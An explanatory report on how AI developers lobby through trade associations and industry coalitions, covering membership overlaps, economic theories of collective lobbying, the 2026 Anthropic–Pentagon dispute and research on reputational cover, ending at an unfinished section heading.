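# Indirect lobbying by AI developers through trade associations and industry coalitions

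## What is indirect lobbying, and which groups do it for AI developers?

Indirect lobbying is the attempt to influence policy through an organisation that a company funds or belongs to, rather than in the company's own name. Most industries do it. The companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, also lobby directly, through staff or hired lobbyists who speak openly for them. Both practices are legal. But when a group with a hundred members sends a legislator a letter, the legislator usually cannot tell which members asked for it, or whether some would have preferred not to send it.

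Maggie O'Neil, a Maine state representative, sponsored one of the toughest data privacy bills in the United States and lost to a broad coalition of business interests. In *How Big Tech leverages its influence in statehouses*, Pluribus News' account of the 2024 legislative sessions, she recalled that legislators very rarely heard from Facebook, Google or Amazon directly. Organisations lobbied for them instead. Pluribus News counted at least a dozen technology trade groups lobbying in state capitals, often alongside the companies' own lobbyists.

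### Associations, coalitions and letters

Companies have three main vehicles for indirect lobbying. One is the trade association, a membership body that represents an industry and is funded mainly by company dues. In the United States it is usually a tax-exempt organisation under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. It has a permanent staff and works on many bills at once, so a member's dues pay for ongoing lobbying, including some the member did not ask for.

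A sponsored coalition is a campaign group that presents itself as an alliance, but one or a few companies founded it or provide most of its funding. The founders may be publicly known, as with the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, or may be hard to identify.

A sign-on letter is even less formal, since several companies or associations sign one letter to policymakers without forming a lasting organisation. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the Pentagon moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military work. On 4 March, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and TechNet sent the White House a joint letter (CCIA, 2026). They warned that such a step against any American company could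 undermine the administration's own aims for AI. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) wrote separately the same day. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), ITI's letter did not mention Anthropic by name.

These types of group are not sharply distinct. Chamber of Progress, for example, calls itself a coalition and its funders "partners", but it has a permanent staff, has received money from more than a dozen companies, and in practice does the work of a trade association.

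### What a member gets for its dues

These groups do much of their lobbying in writing. In a letter of 10 July 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) set out seven priorities for AI legislation. Some were broad, but others were almost instructions for drafting a bill. BSA wanted safety rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, to apply only if a model passed a high threshold of computing power and an evaluation of its capabilities also pointed to a material national security risk. It opposed visible labels on AI-generated content and favoured machine-readable metadata. It also asked for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject.

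Associations also try to change or replace legislation written by others. In September 2026, ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic quit the group over the request, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. After California passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2018, industry lobbyists helped write an alternative model, and Pluribus News reports that more than a dozen states later passed versions of it.

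Trade associations also testify at legislative hearings. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, told a Connecticut legislative committee that existing consumer and privacy statutes already covered the risks addressed by SB 5, an AI bill, and that the committee should advance only the bill's educational provisions. In June, Marty Durbin testified about American leadership in emerging technologies before a US House subcommittee on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce (*Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, 2026). Meetings with policymakers are less visible than hearings. TechNet offers its members direct contact with policymakers and help reaching reporters as benefits of joining.

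Some associations also file lawsuits that a company would otherwise have to file in its own name. NetChoice (2026) sued Nebraska in May over a social media law, and the complaint named YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Reddit and Snap only in listing some of its members.

Associations can also support another party's lawsuit. In June 2026, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI urged a federal court in San Francisco to rule for Anthropic against the Pentagon in a brief, which CCIA published as *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026). The four groups told the court that nobody except themselves, "their members, or their counsel" had paid for the brief. TechNet had announced Anthropic as a member about two years earlier, so that wording could include dues from Anthropic, though nothing in the filing suggests that Anthropic paid for the brief in particular.

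Research is the least visible service that trade associations provide, and its findings can be useful at hearings. In 2026, for example, CCIA's research arm drew on eight surveys of more than 18,000 people to report that 75% of American adults had used generative AI, up from 45% two years before.

NetChoice counted 73 filings of testimony, 103 television appearances and six ongoing lawsuits as plaintiff in 2023. These figures measure activity, and it is much harder to count how often that activity changed a legislator's mind.

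### The main groups

TechNet, founded in 1997, describes itself as a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives. It lobbies in Washington and all 50 states, with offices from Olympia to Tallahassee. It had nearly 90 member companies at the time of the Pluribus News article and more than 100 by March 2026, according to an earlier brief in the Anthropic case that CCIA published.

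NetChoice has worked for online businesses for more than two decades and leans libertarian. Its *About Us* page states a preference for limited government and light-touch regulation. It is the group that sues states over their laws, and it has done so more often over time. Its early targets included a Maine law on how minors use online services and sales tax laws in six other states. It set up a litigation centre in March 2023. By September 2024 it had filed ten suits against new state laws, mostly on social media and children's safety, and had won temporary injunctions in nine, according to LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* (2024).

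Chamber of Progress lobbies Democrats. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of Google's policy and external affairs team, launched it in March 2021. Its first partners included Amazon, Google and Facebook, according to Axios's *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Kovacevich told Pluribus News that the group, like its rivals, spends much of its time fighting bills it opposes, but uses arguments that progressives are more likely to accept, such as that a delivery tax is regressive or that a social media rule could harm marginalised communities. Its corporate partners fund it but have no vote on its positions.

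CCIA is older and is not identified with a political party. Seven technology chief executives founded it in 1972, and it still says it promotes open markets, open systems and open networks. It has offices in Washington, Brussels and the United Kingdom, which makes it useful to members that do business under European rules. It also litigates, and in October 2025 it sued to block a Texas law on children's access to app stores (CCIA, 2025).

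BSA, founded in 1988, represents companies that make software for businesses. It works in more than 20 markets across the United States, Europe and Asia, and specialises in detailed policy filings. In autumn 2024, its AI submissions included testimony for a New York Assembly hearing and comments to authorities in Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong.

ITI, the oldest of the technology groups, dates to 1916. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) says it works on global policy and standards, from digital trade to supply chain security. It also isn't identified with a political party. Its members include chipmakers such as Intel and Nvidia, which gives it more reason than NetChoice to address export controls.

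The US Chamber of Commerce, founded in 1912, represents business in general and has historically been closer to Republicans than to Democrats, but its position on AI is close to that of the technology groups. In March 2026 its chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, welcomed the White House's plan for a single national framework as a way to avoid a patchwork of 50 state regimes (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

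### Who belongs to what

Membership is hard to establish because groups announce new members more readily than departures, and many lists begin with the word "include", so they may be incomplete. The table below gives the latest date on which a group's own page, a court filing, a letter or a news report identified a company as a member or left it off a list. "Unknown" means that the public sources used for the table do not establish whether the company is a member.

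| | TechNet | NetChoice | Chamber of Progress | CCIA | BSA | ITI | US Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joined before Oct 2024 | Not on 2024 list | Unknown | Unknown | Member, Jul 2026 | Member, Sep 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Joined before Oct 2024 | Not on 2024 list | Unknown | Unknown | Not on Jul 2026 list | Left, Sep 2026 | Unknown |
| Google | Member, Jun 2026 | Member, 2026 | Member, Aug 2025 | Member, 2026 | Not on Jul 2026 list | Member, Sep 2026 | Unknown |
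| Meta | Member in Jan 2022; now unknown | Member, May 2026 | Founding partner, 2021; now unknown | Member, Dec 2025 | Not on Jul 2026 list | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Not on 2024 list | Unknown | Unknown | Member, Jul 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Member, Jun 2026 | Member, 2026 | Member, Aug 2025 | Member, 2026 | Not on Jul 2026 list | Member, Mar 2026 | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Sister company X Corp. a member, Nov 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Not on Jul 2026 list | Unknown | Unknown |

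TechNet announced OpenAI as a member first, and Anthropic in its next batch of new members. The exact dates are less clear, but TechNet's *Member Announcements* page places both before the batch that included the AI developer Cohere, which Axios (2024) reported on 1 October 2024. Executives from Google and Amazon sat on TechNet's executive council in June 2026. The entry for Meta is based on a file by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2024), which recorded TechNet's membership page as of January 2022.

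BSA's entries are more certain because BSA (2024) announced OpenAI as a global member on 3 July 2024, and its July 2026 letter names 44 companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI.

Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax* names Meta, Google and Amazon as NetChoice members. The entries marking companies as non-members rely on the *Cleland Declaration*, by NetChoice's general counsel, in a suit against California that began in November 2024, so they may be out of date after two years. The evidence for the xAI entry is weaker still, because Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* names X Corp., the social media company, as a member, which does not show that anyone lobbies through NetChoice for xAI's models.

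The Chamber of Progress entries for Google and Amazon are based on Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page lists both companies, and Biometric Update reported that Meta is a CCIA member.

Google and Amazon each belong to at least five of the seven groups, and OpenAI belongs to at least three. Microsoft's row is mostly blank, probably more because records of its memberships are sparse than because it prefers to lobby alone.

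### Overlapping rosters and the end of the Internet Association

Because the rosters overlap, one company can reach the same legislator several times under several names. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries. Meta is there under its own name, and so is NetChoice, to which Meta belongs. Google is absent. But TechNet, NetChoice and ITI are all on the list, and Google is a member of each. A reader who counts entries would overestimate the number of independent supporters, and one who looks for Google would miss a company whose dues help to fund three of them. (Whether Google itself favoured the framework is another matter, since members do not always agree with their associations.)

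The people who run these groups describe the overlap as a division of labour. Matthew Schruers, CCIA's president, described it to Pluribus News as "a bit of zone defense". There is some evidence for this. Apple belongs to CCIA but not to NetChoice, as Biometric Update noted, and CCIA went to court over the Texas app store law, which Apple opposed. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that tracks the industry's funding of advocacy groups, told Pluribus News that the groups brand themselves for Republicans or for Democrats but all work against regulation. The two accounts can both be true, since groups can divide the work and still want much the same result.

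Low cost helps explain why large companies join so many trade associations. Lynette Spillman, a sociologist at the University of Notre Dame who has written a book on trade associations, told Pluribus News that there is no conclusive evidence that they directly increase their members' profits, but that membership is cheap enough for a big corporation to treat as insurance.

The present arrangement took shape after the Internet Association closed in 2021. The association had represented Google, Facebook, Amazon and other large internet companies in Washington since 2012. Pluribus News describes its end as a realignment and says TechNet now represents companies across the whole technology economy. But no single group took over the association's role. The closure can only partly explain why there are so many groups today, since CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet were already long established and Chamber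 of Progress had launched earlier in 2021.

### The companies that use AI

All seven groups are close to AI developers, the companies that build AI systems, through their members or positions. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their own business, have begun to complain that no group specifically represents them. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter reported in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026), they argued that corporate America had so far had no part in the conversation on AI policy.

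John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies must report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that run on their models, even though those businesses have to manage the risk at their end. He also worried about a "kill switch", because a company that has built a model into a critical system may face a new hazard if the developer abruptly withdraws it after an incident.

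BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had asked the Senate four months earlier to keep any duty to report incidents narrow and to have the reports go to a single national body. That would suit a developer but do little for an airline that wants to hear about a fault in the model it relies on, unless the law also required someone to tell the airline. The council is itself a coalition with a handful of corporate founders, though its name implies that it represents deployers in general, most of whom are far smaller than JPMorgan Chase. But the seven companies put their names to it on the first day. They also share the developers' wish to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits, so the two sides disagree mainly about who bears which duties and who is told what, and much less about whether AI should spread.

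## Why do companies lobby together when they could lobby alone?

Low dues make it easy to join a trade association, but they do not explain why a company would pay at all. When an association defeats a bill, every company in the industry escapes the law, including those that never contributed. Economists call a benefit that everyone in a group receives, whoever paid for it, a collective good, and someone who enjoys it without paying a free rider. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group may fail to lobby even for something all its members want, because each member would rather leave the cost to others.

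### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose ten firms would each lose $10 million if a bill passes, and a campaign costing $20 million would cut the bill's chance of passing by 30 percentage points, from 60% to 30%. Each firm's expected gain, before campaign costs, would be 30% of the amount it has at stake, or $3 million.

| Who pays for the campaign | At stake | Expected gain | Cost | Net result |
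|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten firms, alone | $10m | $3m | $20m | −$17m |
| All ten firms together | $100m | $30m | $20m | +$10m |
| One larger firm, alone | $80m | $24m | $20m | +$4m |

If the ten firms split the cost of the campaign equally, each pays $2 million and gains $3 million. But a firm that drops out pays nothing and still gains $3 million, as long as the others continue. With seven firms left, each pays about $2.9 million, slightly less than it gains. With six, each would pay about $3.3 million, which is more than it gains, so the campaign would end. Up to three firms can therefore free ride, and each of the ten would prefer to be one of them.

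A firm with $80 million at stake would pay for the whole campaign by itself, even though smaller firms would benefit for free, because its stake is above the break-even point of about $67 million. Olson therefore expected industries with few firms, or with one or two much larger than the rest, to lobby more readily. In such an industry, he thought, an association could spread the cost but wasn't essential.

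For larger groups, Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a benefit that only members receive. An association can offer paying members information, contacts or legal help, and spend part of their dues on lobbying. TechNet, for example, offers members direct contact with policymakers. Annual dues also help because members pay before anyone knows which bills will come up, so they do not decide bill by bill whether to contribute.

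### Other reasons to join

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Organization of Interests* (1980) that members could join a group for political reasons. Olson's reasoning assumes that members know how little difference their own contribution makes. Moe pointed out that real members have to guess, and that someone who overestimates their influence may sensibly pay for lobbying. Others may join because they share the group's political aims. A company's policy chief might renew a membership for either reason, or for the services, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the payment.

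Hansen, Mitchell and Drope tested Olson's argument about market structure in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), which studied 1,167 large companies during the 1999–2000 American election cycle. They used eight measures of market structure, such as the share of sales held by an industry's four largest firms, to test whether companies in concentrated industries were more politically active. None of the measures reliably predicted donations or lobbying in the direction that Olson's theory implies. Government contracts, court actions and dealings with federal regulators predicted lobbying much better. The researchers concluded that companies often want private benefits that their competitors cannot share, such as a contract or relief from a particular enforcement action.

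Hansen and colleagues mainly studied what companies do in their own names, but they also found that more than 70% of politically active companies belonged to politically active associations, compared with 13% of inactive ones. Companies seem to use associations to supplement their own lobbyists much more often than to replace them.

The choice may also depend on the issue. *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Tiller, 2000) examined 823 contacts between businesses or their associations and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, in early 1998. The contacts covered 101 issues. A regulator and a telecommunications lawyer rated each one from 1 to 5 on questions such as how far companies' interests coincided and whether lobbying through an association would expose business secrets.

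Large companies relied more on associations when they shared interests and when an association could reserve some benefits for its members. They lobbied alone when secrets were at risk, since an association's other members are often competitors. With each extra point on the scale for the risk of leaks, the probability that no association lobbied on the issue rose by 24 percentage points. Where free riding was easy, large companies lobbied less overall, as Olson would expect, but did a larger share of their lobbying through associations.

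Small companies showed no clear pattern. De Figueiredo and Tiller suggested that many could not afford their own lobbyists, so they were choosing whether to lobby at all. The study covers only a few weeks at one agency and depends on the judgement of two raters, but it is unusual in observing individual contacts with officials.

### When competitors lobby together

In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) found that firms in more competitive industries did more of their lobbying on American trade policy together, although one might expect fierce competitors to find cooperation hardest. They took the lobbying reports filed with the Senate for 1999 to 2001, matched 3,448 companies and associations to industries by hand, and calculated the share of each industry's trade lobbying spending that came from individual firms. They then compared that share with the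 industry's concentration and with how easily customers could substitute one product for another, using a Tobit regression, which suits shares limited to between 0 and 100%.

Industries tended to lobby almost entirely through individual firms or almost entirely through associations. Individual firms did more than 90% of the lobbying in roughly 40% to 55% of industries, and associations did more than 90% in 15% to 20%. Individual firms did a larger share in concentrated industries and in industries whose products were hard to substitute. The estimated tendency to lobby alone was 18 to 28 percentage points higher where substitution was hard than where it was moderately or very easy, but the effect on the observed shares was only about 4 to 6 points.

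Bombardini and Trebbi explain joint lobbying with a model of tariffs. If a tariff lets only one firm raise the price of its nails, builders can buy another firm's nails. The firm would therefore prefer a tariff that covers all nails, which gives it a reason to lobby with its competitors. The maker of an unusual machine tool can profit from a tariff on that tool alone, so it has less need to lobby with others. The explanation is firmer for the effect of how easily buyers can substitute products than for the effect of how concentrated an industry is. In an earlier version of the paper, Bombardini and Trebbi (2009) noted that free riding gets worse as the number of firms grows, which could outweigh the incentive to cooperate. They also found higher protection in industries that lobbied jointly, but left the reason open.

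### What these theories predict for frontier AI

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. On Olson's reasoning, they should lobby actively, and the largest have enough at stake to pay for campaigns alone. Bombardini and Trebbi's finding on concentration also suggests separate lobbying, but their finding on substitution suggests joint lobbying if customers can easily switch between developers' models. It is uncertain which effect is stronger in AI.

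Hansen and colleagues would give less weight to the number of competitors and more to each company's dealings with government, so they would expect a developer with military contracts to keep its own lobbyists. Moe's account makes no firm prediction from market structure, because executives in any industry can overestimate their influence or believe in a cause. De Figueiredo and Tiller's results imply that the same company will switch between methods, using an association to seek federal preemption of state laws, which many developers want, and lobbying alone when its case depends on details of an unreleased model.

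The largest developers lobby both alone and through associations. Google and Amazon belong to most of the main groups and also employ their own lobbyists, which fits the FCC study best. This does not refute Bombardini and Trebbi, who measured lobbying spending on trade policy rather than association membership. Their model also depends on a favour that a government can grant to one firm. A tariff can cover a single product, but most AI bills apply to every developer above some threshold, so a company has less to gain by lobbying alone. The associations also cover much more than frontier AI, and most of TechNet's members do not build frontier models.

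### Expertise, reach and numbers

Companies in an association can share specialists. TechNet runs an Innovation Legal Center, which hires outside litigators, files briefs in other parties' cases and can sue in TechNet's name. TechNet says it also intervenes in court to defend laws the industry likes. Few young companies would keep lawyers for all of this. Even a large developer might rarely need an expert in federal procurement law, the subject of the associations' briefs in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

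A company lobbying alone would also find it hard to match an association's reach across state capitals. State legislatures often consider similar bills in the same months, so the company would need staff or contractors in each capital. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reported that growing companies want trade associations for support and to fight unwanted bills. The new members included ElevenLabs, which makes AI audio that imitates real voices. Bills on voice cloning could appear in many states at once, and TechNet already has lobbyists there.

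Lobbying through an association can make a company's position look more widely held. A legislator may dismiss one company's request as self-interest but take the same request more seriously from an association of hundreds of companies. The company may also hope that the association will shield its reputation if the request is unpopular. But a large membership does not prove that every member agrees. When Anthropic left ITI over a disagreement about chip export controls, an ITI spokesperson told Axios that the membership was "aligned" on the issue.

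### Cover for a company in political danger

Associations can also defend a company when its competitors might hesitate to do so under their own names. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Anthropic wanted to restrict the military's use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About 90 minutes later, according to a CCIA brief, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Other AI companies with government contracts had reason to be careful about defending Anthropic publicly.

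TechNet, CCIA, SIIA and BSA did not name Anthropic in their joint letter of 4 March, which TechNet published as *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026). They called the company "a major domestic AI firm" and wrote that they were concerned about the precedent "rather than the treatment of any one company". They praised the administration's AI policies and asked it to resolve its concerns through established procurement procedures. CCIA did name Anthropic in the headline of its own press release that day. ITI warned in a separate letter to Hegseth that uncertainty among suppliers could threaten the military's access to the best products, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic* (2026).

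The White House must have known that the associations meant Anthropic. But by leaving out the company's name and arguing about the precedent, the associations could oppose the designation without endorsing Anthropic's position on surveillance or weapons. Their members, which included Google and Apple, could benefit from that opposition without signing anything themselves.

Anthropic sued in its own name on 9 March. Four days later, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI filed their first brief in support, without BSA. They argued that the Pentagon had bypassed the procedures Congress required, and that contractors now struggled to work out whether Anthropic's model Claude had contributed to their products. They also argued that the government might have violated Anthropic's right to free speech, a right their own members wanted to preserve. They told the court that they were not defending Anthropic's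 contract positions or judging any particular AI safety restriction.

This division of labour fits the theories fairly well. Anthropic had by far the most at stake and went to court itself, like the large firm in Olson's argument. Each of the other companies had a smaller interest in the precedent, and an association let them act on it with little effort. The associations also kept to the interest their members were most likely to share, which was predictable rules for selling to the government. But neither the letter nor the brief names the members that asked for it, so it is unclear how much of the initiative came from Anthropic.

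The court in San Francisco sided with Anthropic twice, as CCIA recounted in *Tech Industry Encouraged by California Federal Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026). In late March, the judge temporarily blocked the designation and cited the associations' brief. On 27 August, she ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected expression. TechNet said this ruling also cited the core arguments of a brief it had led. The citations are evidence that the judge found the briefs useful, but she might well have reached the same result without them.

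The associations also filed a brief in Washington, with less success. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to reject Anthropic's parallel challenge under a different statute. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused to revise a contract term, not because of the company's speech. In *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), CCIA's president, Matthew Schruers, said the ruling "should alarm any government contractor". CCIA now named Anthropic freely but still presented the case as a threat to contractors in general. Anthropic petitioned the court again on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

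## Does speaking through an association protect a company's reputation?

In 2020, the European Union began debating "Euro 7", stricter limits on vehicle exhaust. Volkswagen, Europe's largest carmaker, opposed them but made no public statement. It lobbied through two trade associations, one European and one German. Robert Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, also complained about the cost, but it answered the public consultations in its own name and arranged its own meetings with policymakers.

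Toenshoff (2026) argues in *Collective irresponsibility* that reputation explains the difference. Cost and expertise do not, since Volkswagen had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch. Neither carmakers nor parts makers disagreed much among themselves about the rules. Volkswagen sells to the public, has outside shareholders and had already been through a scandal over its exhaust emissions. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its car parts division does not sell directly to drivers. The contrast is not perfect, because Bosch does sell drills and dishwashers to households. A year later, when the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines, Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars and lobbied in its own name for strict carbon dioxide targets.

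### The theory

Toenshoff starts from the premise that lobbying openly for something unpopular can hurt a company. A company that opposes a rule reveals what it wants and suggests that it is far from ready to comply. Few customers or small investors read consultation responses, but journalists and campaign groups do, and leaks or freedom of information requests can expose private meetings. Customers may then buy elsewhere, shareholders may file hostile motions, and good candidates may not apply for jobs.

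An association reduces the damage to a company's reputation by making it harder for outsiders to trace a lobbying position to that company. Associations do not represent every member on every question, so an association's position is weak evidence of any one member's view. Even if outsiders blame all the members equally, no company looks worse than its competitors, and a customer who wants to punish them has to give up the product altogether. The association itself is less vulnerable to public anger because its income comes from dues. Its members may value it for taking positions that they would rather not take themselves.

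A company with a popular position wants the credit for it, so it has a reason to lobby alone. Toenshoff treats an association's position as a weighted average of what its members want, with more weight for those that lobby it harder. When members agree on something unpopular, the companies most exposed to public opinion should stay silent and leave the lobbying to the association. When members disagree, companies on the popular side can lobby openly, while those on the unpopular side depend more on the association and so have more reason to fight over its position.

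Associations can therefore be expected to lean towards the less popular opinions in their industry. The combustion engine debate is consistent with this, as Volkswagen, Ford and Volvo supported the phase-out while powerful motor industry associations opposed it.

Toenshoff also suggests that anonymity may be the only private benefit a large member needs, which would help solve Olson's free-rider problem. This goes too far, because a company that never joins is even harder to blame and still benefits if the association wins. Anonymity can explain why a company that wants influence over an association's position would join and keep quiet, but not why it wants to pay for that influence.

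The theory applies mainly to large companies, which can afford to lobby alone and attract press coverage when they do. It also requires customers who can switch to another company, so it doesn't fit a local electricity monopoly, which faces little risk from a boycott.

### What the lobbying scores show

Toenshoff first tested the theory on climate policy, using scores from InfluenceMap, a non-profit that rates companies' and associations' observed lobbying from 0 to 100 by how well it fits the Paris climate agreement. For each of more than 450 companies, Toenshoff compared the company's own score with the average for its associations. About 38% of the companies counted as consumer-facing, meaning that they sell recognisable products to the public in a competitive market. Apple was in this group, but SAP, which sells software to businesses, was not. Apple's own lobbying scored 86, while its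 associations averaged 64.

The difference between company and association was about 7 points larger for consumer-facing companies than for others, and about 5 points larger when Toenshoff compared companies within the same sector. In the supporting information to *Collective Irresponsibility*, the within-sector figure falls to 3.6 points if borderline companies, such as oil producers with petrol stations, count as half consumer-facing.

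Part of the difference came from the positions companies took. When a company and its associations both took a position on the same climate topic, consumer-facing companies were greener than their associations in 72% of cases, compared with 63% for other companies.

The rest came from companies saying nothing. Where associations were hostile to climate policy, consumer-facing companies were silent in an estimated 33.5% of cases, compared with 26% for other companies. Where associations supported climate policy, consumer-facing companies were silent less often than others, in about 4% of cases compared with 10.5%. This reversal is good evidence for the theory, because consumer-facing companies would have been quieter in both situations if they were simply more cautious about politics.

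The 63% figure is harder to interpret. Companies without retail customers were also usually greener than their associations, so consumers cannot be the whole explanation. Toenshoff suggests investors and staff as other explanations. But the same pattern would appear if associations gave most weight to the members with the most to lose from climate policy, regardless of public opinion. The scores also do not show whether a company and its association were talking about the same bill. Toenshoff does not treat the results as proof of cause and effect.

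### What customers do when they find out

The theory assumes that customers react differently to lobbying by a company than to lobbying by an association. Toenshoff tested this with a survey experiment on 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Everyone read that flying produces a lot of carbon dioxide and that the EU was considering a tax on jet fuel and a stricter emissions trading system. Each person then read none, some or all of three statements: that one unnamed airline had opposed these measures, that another had supported them, and that the association Airlines for Europe had opposed them. This gave eight groups, including a control group that read none.

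The participants then imagined booking a holiday. They chose between the two airlines four times, once at equal fares and three times with the airline that opposed the measures (or its counterpart in the control group) cheaper by €4, €8 or €30. They also chose between each airline and a slower train at the same price. The table shows how far each condition moved people towards the airline that supported the measures, compared with the control group.

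| What people read about | Shift towards the supportive airline |
|---|---|
| The opposing airline | 28 points |
| The supportive airline | 28 points |
| Both airlines | 38 points |
| The association only | 2 points (not statistically significant) |
| The association and the opposing airline | 21 points |
| The association and the supportive airline | 30 points |
| The association and both airlines | 36 points |

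The 28-point effect of reading about the opposing airline is an average over the four fares. At equal fares, the effect was 14 points. It was larger when the opposing airline was €4 cheaper. Almost half of those who had read about the lobbying then chose the more expensive flight, compared with only about 10% of the control group. The average effect was also larger among people more worried about climate change, at about 32 points, than among those less worried, at 11 points.

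News of the association's lobbying alone did not significantly move people between airlines or, in the sample as a whole, from planes to trains. Italians who read it were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose either airline over the train. But they were also less willing to say they would fly less in future, so the shift toward trains may well be due to chance.

About 72% of people who read only about the association guessed that each airline was a member, so the association did not protect the airlines by hiding them. These readers also found both airlines' flights less attractive, by about 0.6 and 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They blamed both companies, but this gave them no reason to choose one over the other.

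This kind of protection is weak if a competitor publicly takes the popular side. When people read that the association had opposed the measures and one airline had supported them, they shifted 30 points towards that airline, although they had read nothing about the other airline's lobbying. The shift would have been 38 points if the other airline had opposed the measures in its own name, without the association, so staying silent reduced the shift by only about 8 points.

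Real customers would probably react less, as Toenshoff accepts, since they rarely read about an airline's lobbying just before booking and have to spend their own money. The lack of reaction to the association's lobbying is more convincing, because people could have said they would take the train without having to do so, yet most countries' samples showed no sign of such a shift. Toenshoff also interviewed lobbyists, and one association representative described member companies as "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying.

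### What investors do when secret payments come out

Toenshoff's experiment did not include investors, but other researchers have studied how share prices move when a company's hidden political payments become public. In *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, Werner (2017) studied an accidental disclosure from September 2014, when the New York Times named 91 companies that had given money to a non-profit controlled by the Republican Governors Association. Shares in the 66 publicly traded companies did better than expected, on average, around the disclosure, especially in heavily regulated industries. But shares did worse than expected at companies whose shareholders had recently filed a resolution asking for disclosure of political spending.

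A replication, *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021), found the opposite average effect. It examined a 2011 leak that revealed the corporate sponsors of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators. According to *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, an article from Werner's business school, Texas McCombs, more than 59% of the 169 companies had negative returns. Average losses ranged from 0.06% to 2.66%, depending on the period measured. Losses were larger for companies with liberal-leaning employees and smaller for those with a strong record of social responsibility.

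Werner's explanation is that investors saw the governors' group as a legitimate way to gain access, while ALEC was already in trouble over its positions on gun laws and voter registration. If so, the group's reputation mattered more than the secrecy of the payment. Neither group is an ordinary trade association, and Werner thinks lobbying through trade associations looks more legitimate. A company that openly belongs to one conceals less, but it also has less to fear from a leak.

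*Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* (Jia, Markus and Werner, 2023) models when law-abiding companies would choose to conceal their political activity. It distinguishes organisational concealment, such as having a think tank lobby for the company, from informational concealment, which means manipulating public information to hide the lobbying. According to Texas McCombs' *What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, the model predicts that companies conceal more when concealment is cheap or the penalty for being caught is low, when a lawmaker is hard to win over, and when they would receive most of a policy's benefits or bear most of its costs.

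The last prediction suggests a limit to what associations can hide. A company that wants something only for itself would have to persuade its competitors in the association to help pay for it, so a coalition that it founded and controls would probably suit it better.

Politicians may also have reputations to protect. Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021), in *Corporate Political Power*, studied S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2009. As a company's reputation worsened, it relied less on donations from its political action committee and more on lobbying. The public can trace those donations to a particular politician, but usually can't do the same for lobbying. McDonnell and Werner found a similar shift after consumer boycotts in *Into the Dark*. Shanor and colleagues argue that politicians do not want to be seen taking money from a disreputable company. If so, a company may use less visible methods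 because politicians avoid it in public, whatever its customers think.

Their measure counts all of a company's own reported lobbying as the less traceable method, so it does not test association lobbying directly. They also doubt that associations are central to corporate politics, because companies conduct most political activity individually and an association's members are often rivals. But a legislator who would rather not be seen meeting an unpopular AI developer might still meet its association.

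### Does the theory apply to AI developers?

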